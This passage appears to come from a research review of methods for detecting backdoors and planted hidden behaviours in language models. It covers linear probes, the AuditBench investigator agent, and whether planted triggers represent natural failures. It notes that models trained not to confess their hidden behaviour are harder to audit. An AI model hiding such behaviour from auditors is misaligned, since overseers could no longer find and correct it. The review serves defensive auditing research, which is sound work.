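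Linear probes, which use a single direction in the internal activity, did much better. Using triggers planted in 40 language models, the researchers compared average activity with and without an active backdoor. At the best layer for each trigger, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935. The mean was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's output immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the output could appear anywhere later. The probes needed labelled examples of the active backdoor, so they can only recognise triggers that are already known.

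*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours. An investigator agent, an AI system that questions a model and can use different tools, tries to find the behaviour without knowing what it is. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's answers, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the agent.

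The method used to plant a behaviour also affected how easily the agent found it. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to investigate than models trained on demonstrations, and models that were better trained not to confess were harder to investigate. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the test models were trained.

Some planted behaviours may not be reliable enough to test detection tools fairly, since a tool may miss a behaviour because the model rarely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

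### How well planted triggers represent natural failures

Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be easier to find than real bugs, because poisoning creates an unusually strong link between a feature and an output. They are also unsure how much a poor result on their benchmark should count against a tool, because the benchmark has few triggers and a multiple-choice format. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues call finding planted triggers a "basic sanity check". That seems the right standard, because the benchmark can show that a tool finds some known faults but can't be used to estimate how many unknown ones it would find.

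Detection results for strong triggers don't always carry over to weaker ones, which may be more realistic. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on backdoors that had been too unreliable for the programme's official tests. On question-answering models, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. On a set of only 12 large language models, some detectors that had been perfect in the official test did much worse, and in the worst case little better than guessing.

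*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about language models. It uses planted behaviours to test interpretability tools but says it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

The competition's two most successful methods might not find natural trojans, because both used an unpoisoned network to separate the planted trigger from ordinary associations. A natural trojan is itself an ordinary association, and Tao and colleagues found that many such triggers work across networks trained on the same data. A clean reference network would therefore probably have the same fault, and comparing the two networks could hide it.
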